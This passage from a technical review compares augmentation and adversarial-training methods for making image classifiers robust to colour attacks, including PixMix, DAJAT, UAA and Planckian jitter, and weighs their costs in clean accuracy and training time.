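|---|---|---|
| Colours equally common | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

When green and blue were rare, RandMix seldom produced them, so the classifier hardly learned to handle them. AdvMix searched for colours that the classifier got wrong, so the rarity of green and blue made almost no difference. When all colours were equally common, RandMix was 3.5 points better than AdvMix, and Gowal and colleagues suggest that unstable adversarial training may be the reason. Rarity had a much smaller effect on a convolutional network tested on digits in many colours. Even with the most skewed generator, the network scored 97.6% with RandMix and 98.8% with AdvMix.

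Ordinary hue augmentation rarely has this problem, because the developer can sample evenly from the whole colour wheel. A learned model of colour may not cover the wheel evenly, because it reproduces the colours common in its training data. The test also measured average-case accuracy, since the colours of the test digits were random. The main results don't include accuracy under an attack that chose the colours.

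The method also helped on photographs of faces, where AdvMix detected smiles with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for RandMix and 90.2% for ordinary training. These photographs were unaltered, so this result, too, is not direct evidence about robustness to a colour attack.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas similarly search over learned variation. Their model-based robust training, as Wang and colleagues describe it, generates adversarial versions of natural changes such as snow, shadow and loss of colour. Loss of colour only moves a picture towards grey, so robustness to it may not extend to other recolourings, such as a truck turning from red to green.

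### PixMix with adversarial training

PixMix produces a huge variety of colours but does not look for those that fool the network. L-infinity adversarial training does search, but only among small pixel changes. Kaufmann and colleagues combined the two on CIFAR-10, using the TRADES form of adversarial training. Its loss is

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+d)\big).$$

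The first term rewards the right answer on the unattacked picture. The second penalizes the network if a change $d$ within the bound $\varepsilon$ can shift its class probabilities, and $\beta$ balances the two terms.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
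| L-infinity, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

Adding PixMix to adversarial training raises UA2 by 7.8 points at the smaller bound and 6.0 at the larger one, and clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The network trained with PixMix alone apparently had a different architecture, so its 15.0% is only roughly comparable. The gains from adding PixMix at a given bound don't depend on that figure.

Adding PixMix also works better than doubling the attack's strength in training. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 without PixMix raises UA2 by 4.1 points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.0 points, whereas adding PixMix at 4/255 raises UA2 by nearly twice as much without lowering clean accuracy. Other changes to the training had effects of similar size. Kaufmann and colleagues reached a UA2 of 45.8% with L2 adversarial training and no PixMix, though with only 82.3% clean accuracy. L-infinity training at 4/255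 on a thousand times as many pictures as CIFAR-10 contains, all of them generated, gave 92.4% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 51.5%. Part of PixMix's benefit may therefore come from giving adversarial training more varied data, regardless of colour.

The evidence on colour attacks is indirect, because this comparison has no separate scores for Glitch and Kaleidoscope, the most colourful of the core attacks, or for the HSV attack. The gain of 7.8 points is an average over eight attacks, so it could come mostly from wood grain, snow or warping. The attacks also used plain PGD, and the gain might be smaller against a stronger search.

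### Why strong augmentation can hurt adversarial training

PixMix's success is somewhat surprising, because several groups had found that strong augmentation did not help adversarial training. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, measured this problem using AutoAugment, which includes changes of saturation, brightness and contrast. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks, one with only crops and flips and the other with AutoAugment as well. They tested both on unaltered pictures and on pictures randomly altered by AutoAugment.

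| | Crops and flips | AutoAugment added |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Unaltered pictures, L-infinity attack | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Randomly altered pictures | 63.8% | 76.4% |
| Randomly altered pictures, L-infinity attack | 37.1% | 43.2% |

The second row shows that AutoAugment lowers robust accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 2 points. The last row is more relevant to colour attacks. When the picture already has strange colours before the attacker makes small pixel changes, the network trained with AutoAugment is 6 points more accurate. A larger Wide ResNet gained 8 points in the same test. However, AutoAugment also rotates and shifts pictures, and it chose all its alterations at random. The attack optimized only the pixel changes, so this was not a test against optimized recolouring.

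Addepalli and colleagues explain the loss on ordinary pictures with a bound from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

$$e_{\text{test}}\le e_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac12\,d(\text{aug},\text{test})+\lambda.$$

Here $e_{\text{aug}}$ is the network's error on augmented pictures, $d$ measures how far these are from ordinary test pictures, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error a single network can reach on both. More varied training pictures reduce overfitting, but stronger augmentation makes $d$ larger. Adversarial training also takes up much of a network's capacity, because the network has to be right throughout a neighbourhood of every picture. A small network may have too little capacity left to handle strange colours as well.

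The argument about capacity fits the finding that larger networks gain more from augmentation. Their evidence on distance is less convincing. They measured the distance between augmented and unaltered pictures with FID, which compares sets of pictures using a trained network's features. Attacking both sets raised the distance from 37.6 to 43.8 for AutoAugment and from 24.0 to 33.4 for crops and flips. AutoAugment's pictures were further from the unaltered ones both before and after the attack, but the attack increased the distance more for crops and flips, a mild augmentation that does no harm.

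### DAJAT: separate normalization for strange colours

Their remedy, Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT), trains on mild and strong augmentations side by side. The recommended version makes three copies of each picture, one with only a crop and flip and two with AutoAugment added. It attacks each copy separately, using two gradient steps and a perturbation bound that grows from zero to 8/255 during training. It then averages the copies' TRADES losses and adds a consistency term like AugMix's.

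The mild and strong copies share nearly all the network's weights but use separate batch normalization layers. At prediction time the network uses only the layers for mild copies. These layers hold 0.05% of the parameters, but in a version with three AutoAugment copies, sharing one set of layers lowered accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 43.6%. Sharing the layers and also removing the consistency term lowered it to 4.2%.

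With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DAJAT reached 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.0% clean accuracy, compared with 49.7% and 80.4% for a similar TRADES-based defence that used about the same compute. The robustness gain is fragile, since training that defence for 200 epochs instead of 110 also gave 51.5%. A longer DAJAT run with more attack steps reached 52.5%. Gains were larger where training data were scarce for the task. On Imagenette, for example, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.9% to 62.3%.

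Addepalli and colleagues also tried single augmentations. The table shows accuracy under an L-infinity attack on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, first when every training picture receives the augmentation, and then when DAJAT combines one copy augmented this way with a mildly augmented copy.

| Augmentation | Used directly | Within DAJAT |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Brightness | 46.4% | 50.9% |
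| Contrast | 46.5% | 50.8% |
| Colour balance | 49.9% | 51.5% |
| Colour jitter | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAugment | 48.1% | 51.2% |
| AugMix | 48.8% | 50.4% |

Colour balance, which is AutoAugment's saturation change, does almost no harm when used directly and scores highest within DAJAT. Brightness and contrast changes lower the score by about 3.5 points when used directly, and DAJAT recovers the loss.

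It is less clear whether colour balance adds anything. Two mild copies without colour changes score 51.3%, only 0.2 points less. Another table in the same paper gives 49.9% for what seems to be the same setup, which would make the gain 1.6 points. DAJAT evidently keeps colour augmentation from harming L-infinity robustness, but these figures don't establish that the colour changes improve it.

Addepalli and colleagues report results under L-infinity attacks and common corruptions but not under a colour attack. The effect of a colour attack is hard to predict because the network has separate layers for ordinary and strongly augmented pictures, and its accuracy depends on which set is used. On a Wide ResNet, classifying unaugmented pictures with the layers for strong augmentation lowered accuracy under attack from 57.2% to 44.5%. A truck that an attacker had turned green would pass through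 the layers for ordinary pictures, even though the network learned about strange colours mainly through the other set. Testing both sets under a hue attack would show how much of that learning carries over.

### An adversarial augmentation prepared in advance

DAJAT still attacks every copy of every picture during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, try to avoid that computation with the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA). They train a generator network that takes a picture and returns a small change, bounded by 0.03 per pixel value, meant to raise a classifier's loss. At the start of every epoch they replace the classifier with a new, randomly initialized one, so that the generator can't specialize in the weaknesses of any one network. After ten epochs they freeze the generator and use it as an ordinary augmentation when training the final classifier.

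They combine UAA with random augmentations and soft labels, which train the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class. Random erasing, AugMix and soft labels gave 33.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and adding UAA raised this to 51.2%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%, compared with the 78.5% they report for PGD adversarial training.

There are good reasons to doubt the robustness figures. Soft labels alone raised AugMix's accuracy under a single-step gradient attack from 3.8% to 44.2%, which may reflect flattened gradients instead of real robustness. The adversarially trained network scored 68.0% under ten-step PGD but only 49.0% under the single-step attack, although the ten-step attack should do at least as much damage. For comparison, Addepalli and colleagues measured 52.2% under AutoAttack for PGD adversarial training of the same architecture. Wang, Li and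 colleagues also report 51.2% in one table and 48.8% in another for what appears to be the same UAA network. They did not run AutoAttack, which would be the obvious check.

Their tests cover small pixel changes, common corruptions and geometric changes, but no colour attack. UAA's own changes would prepare a model poorly for one. The generator returns a single number per pixel, and if the program adds that number equally to red, green and blue, the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue. Any protection against a hue shift would then have to come from the random augmentations used alongside UAA in training.

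## What the augmentations cost in accuracy on unaltered images

Most of the pictures a classifier receives aren't attacks, so a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs can easily do more harm than good. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy. Random augmentation mostly avoids this and often raises accuracy, probably because changing each picture in every epoch makes the training set harder to memorize.

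### Each method against its own baseline

The table compares each network's clean accuracy with the baseline in the same paper. All the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s. The CIFAR-10 results from the AugMix paper are averages over four networks.

| Data set | Training | Source | Baseline | With this training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AugMix | AugMix paper | 76.1% | 77.6% | +1.5 |
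| ImageNet | AugMix | PixMix paper | 76.1% | 77.2% | +1.1 |
| ImageNet | PixMix | PixMix paper | 76.1% | 77.4% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet | IPMix | Huang and colleagues | 76.1% | 77.8% | +1.7 |
| ImageNet | Stylized and ordinary pictures | AugMix paper | 76.1% | 72.8% | −3.3 |
| ImageNet | Stylized and ordinary pictures | PixMix paper | 76.1% | 74.6% | −1.5 |
| ImageNet | DeepAugment with AugMix | Kaufmann and colleagues | 76.1% | 75.8% | −0.3 |
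| ImageNet | L2 adversarial training | Kaufmann and colleagues | 76.1% | 56.1% | −20.0 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity adversarial training | Kaufmann and colleagues | 76.1% | 54.5% | −21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | AugMix paper | 94.6% | 94.9% | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | PixMix paper | 95.6% | 95.7% | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PixMix | PixMix paper | 95.6% | 95.8% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | AugMix paper | 94.6% | 82.7% | −11.9 |

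The gains on ImageNet may come partly from longer training. In the AugMix paper, the standard network apparently trained for only 90 epochs, half as long as the AugMix network. The baseline in the PixMix paper has the same accuracy as the standard network in the other papers, so it may not have had the 90 extra epochs that the augmented networks got.

The augmented networks in the PixMix paper trained for equally long, and most of them are within half a point of each other in clean accuracy. AutoAugment has the highest, 77.6%, even though it includes changes of saturation, brightness and contrast. Such moderate changes evidently don't reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet.

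Training on stylized pictures lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even when the network also trains on ordinary ones. Texture is useful evidence in ordinary photographs, and stylized training makes the network rely on it less. Training on stylized pictures alone would presumably lower accuracy further, because the training set would contain no ordinary textures. In the AugMix paper, training on both kinds of picture lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding AugMix recovers 2 of them.

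On CIFAR-10 the gains in clean accuracy are so small that they could be chance. They are larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training pictures per class. AugMix gained 0.7 points there and PixMix gained 1.0, from 78.7% to 79.7%. When PixMix used only feature visualizations instead of its full collection of outside pictures, it was more robust to PGD, but its clean accuracy was 78.5%, slightly below the baseline.

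### How common attacks must be for adversarial training to pay

Suppose a share $q$ of the pictures come from an attacker, and take UA2 as the accuracy on those pictures. A standard ResNet-50 then classifies $76.1(1-q)+1.6q$ percent of all pictures correctly, and the L2-trained one $56.1(1-q)+13.9q$ percent. The L2-trained network does better only if

$$q>\frac{20.0}{20.0+12.3}\approx 62\%.$$

Few systems face attacks that often, but a mistake on an attacked picture may do far more harm than one on an unaltered picture. If it is $c$ times as harmful, the 12.3 in the denominator becomes $12.3c$, and with $c=100$ the threshold falls to 1.6%.

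AugMix raises UA2 only slightly, but it doesn't lower clean accuracy, so a developer can use it without knowing how common attacks are. This is the main practical argument for random augmentation.

Milder adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less but also gives less protection. With an L2 bound of 1 instead of 5, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 69.1% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.4%. CutMix, which involves no attack, gave nearly the same UA2 (6.1%) with 78.6% clean accuracy.

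How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses also depends on the network and the data. ConvNeXt-Base, a newer and larger network, scores 83.8% on unaltered images with standard training and 76.1% with L-infinity adversarial training, while its UA2 rises from 9.7% to 22.3%. The threshold for this network is 38%. On CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial training with a small bound and a thousand times as many images, all generated, gave 95.2% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 51.2%. PixMix alone gave about the same clean accuracy but less than a third of the UA2, so augmentation no longer has an advantage in clean accuracy when adversarial training uses that much data.

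### When colour identifies the class

None of the augmentations in the table shifts every hue in a picture by a large angle, so we can infer little from their small accuracy losses about training that does. Suppose lemons have a hue of 55 degrees and oranges 30 degrees, and that nothing else distinguishes them. With the common jitter setting of up to 36 degrees either way, lemons in the training pictures have hues between 19 and 91 degrees, and oranges between −6 and 66. An unaltered lemon's hue lies in both ranges and is equally common among lemons and oranges in training, so the network can do no better than chance on it. With shifts of up to 10 degrees, the ranges don't overlap, and the network can still separate the two by colour.

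In general, hue jitter of up to $h$ degrees stops a model from using colour to distinguish two classes whose hues differ by less than $h$ degrees. Shifts over the whole colour wheel do this for every pair of classes. Including unaltered pictures in training keeps colour partly useful, because each class then appears most often in its own colour. Real classes also differ in shape and texture, and accuracy falls most where those differences are small. The AugMix paper shows a bird that seems to belong to a different species after an augmentation swaps its colours.

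Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shift training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points when the shifts were drawn from the whole colour wheel. Many developers would accept that loss for so large a gain under attack. Kantipudi and colleagues' random channel mixing lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on the same data. Volpi and Murino's random chains, which can tint a picture but not rotate its hues, lowered it by only 0.2 points.

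### Planckian jitter

One way to keep colour as evidence is to allow only the colour changes that ordinary lighting produces. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, simulate the light of a glowing black body, which is orange at low temperatures and bluish at high ones. Planck's law gives its strength at wavelength $\lambda$ and temperature $T$:

$$\sigma_T(\lambda)=\frac{2\pi hc^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)},$$

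where $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. For each picture the program

1. draws a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin;
2. converts the spectrum into a red, a green and a blue factor;
3. multiplies the three colour channels by these factors;
4. changes the brightness and contrast.

Planckian jitter can give a white wall an orange cast, but it can't turn a red truck green. For example, with red, green and blue factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.7, a grey pixel (120, 120, 120) becomes light brown (144, 120, 84), while a red pixel (200, 20, 20) becomes (240, 20, 14), which is still red.

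Zini and colleagues tested colour jitter in self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. They then froze the network and used labels to train a linear classifier on its features. Colour jitter probably does more damage in self-supervised training than in ordinary training, because the network has no labels from which to learn that colour matters.

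On 32×32-pixel images of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy was 30.0% with standard colour jitter, 36.5% with no colour augmentation and 42.8% with Planckian jitter. Standard jitter includes random conversion to greyscale, and omitting only that step raised its accuracy to 37.0%. On CIFAR-100, where colour matters less, standard jitter did best, with 59.9% compared with 47.3% for Planckian jitter and 41.9% for no colour augmentation. Without large colour changes, the network can match the two copies of an image by colour and learns less about shape.

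The results were more mixed for networks trained on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels. In the last two rows of the table, the classifier uses the features of two networks together.

| Training | Birds | Vegetables and fruit | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard jitter | 54.5% | 67.6% | 71.4% | 93.2% |
| Planckian jitter | 56.3% | 65.8% | 77.4% | 90.3% |
| Two networks with standard jitter | 56.2% | 70.6% | 73.5% | 93.1% |
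| One network with each | 60.7% | 74.7% | 80.5% | 94.0% |

Planckian jitter still helps with birds and textures, but it now does worse than standard jitter on flowers and vegetables. At this resolution the shape and texture of a petal are easy to see, so colour adds less. Reducing the flower pictures to 64×64 pixels and enlarging them again cut accuracy from 91.9% to 49.2% with standard jitter, but only from 89.2% to 70.1% with Planckian jitter. Combining the features learned with each kind of jitter gives the best results. The gain isn't just from having two networks, since combining two trained with standard jitter does clearly worse.

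A network that relies on colour is vulnerable to attacks that remove it. When Zini and colleagues converted the flower pictures to greyscale, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 21.4% for the network trained with Planckian jitter, but only from 92.7% to 89.5% for the one trained with standard jitter. If an attacker may remove all the colour from a picture, the Planckian network's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 21.4%. It handles realistic lighting better, however. On re-lit pictures, its accuracy stayed almost constant between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the standard network's accuracy declined as the light moved away from white.

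### Classes that lose while the average rises

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while greatly reducing accuracy on particular classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several random-crop strengths. As the smallest allowed crop shrank from the whole picture to 8% of it, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, also reported losses of up to 20% in individual ImageNet classes.

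Such losses seem to affect few classes. For 26 classes (2.6%), a statistical test rejected at 99% confidence the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. Chance alone would explain at most about ten. The share was 0.7% for a vision transformer and zero for a small ConvNeXt. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also causes such losses. With it, the share was 15.3% in the same test on ResNet-50.

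These experiments varied cropping, not colour. For colour jitter, Balestriero and colleagues only tested six already trained networks on jittered images. The networks could still recognise some classes at any jitter strength but struggled with others after slight changes. The researchers take this as a sign that the same jitter preserves the label in some classes and destroys it in others. It could also mean that the networks were fragile, since a person might still recognise the object.

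Turning off an augmentation for the classes it harms may not help. Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping pictures of the harmed classes, but accuracy on those classes fell about as much as before. Those classes make up only 1% to 5% of the total, so the network still learns mostly from cropped pictures. A developer who exempts lemons and oranges from hue jitter could run into the same problem. If it were solved, choosing the best crop strength for each class would give an average accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 77.1% for the standard setting.

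### Small networks and stacked augmentations

Small networks may lack the capacity for strong augmentation on top of adversarial training, but there is little evidence that augmentation alone reduces their accuracy more than that of large networks. In the AugMix paper, a small all-convolutional network lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, while the other three networks gained between 0.1 and 0.9. Huang and colleagues found that AugMix lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.7 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, AugMix lowered the accuracy of only the largest of the four networks, a Wide ResNet, which lost 0.4 points.

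Using too many augmentations at once is a clearer risk to clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.7% to 79.8% by combining Mixup and CutMix. Adding AugMix lowered it to 76.6% and eliminated the gain on corrupted images.

### Training time

AugMix's consistency loss requires the network to classify three versions of each picture, which roughly triples the computation per step. Preparing the pictures also takes time. Each of the two altered versions goes through three chains averaging two operations each, so AugMix needs about twelve operations per picture. PixMix needs about two operations per picture and classifies only one version.

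The ImageNet network in the AugMix paper processed three versions of each picture for 180 epochs instead of 90, or about six times as many images as a standard network. Developers can avoid most of this extra computation by dropping the consistency loss. In the PixMix paper, AugMix still raised accuracy on unaltered images without it.

Style transfer and DeepAugment process images before training starts, but DeepAugment saves two altered copies of each image, which triples the number of images per epoch. Colour jitter takes much less computation, and Zini and colleagues found that Planckian jitter runs faster than torchvision's colour jitter on a CPU.

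Adversarial training costs far more, about eleven times as much computation as standard training if the attack takes ten PGD steps.
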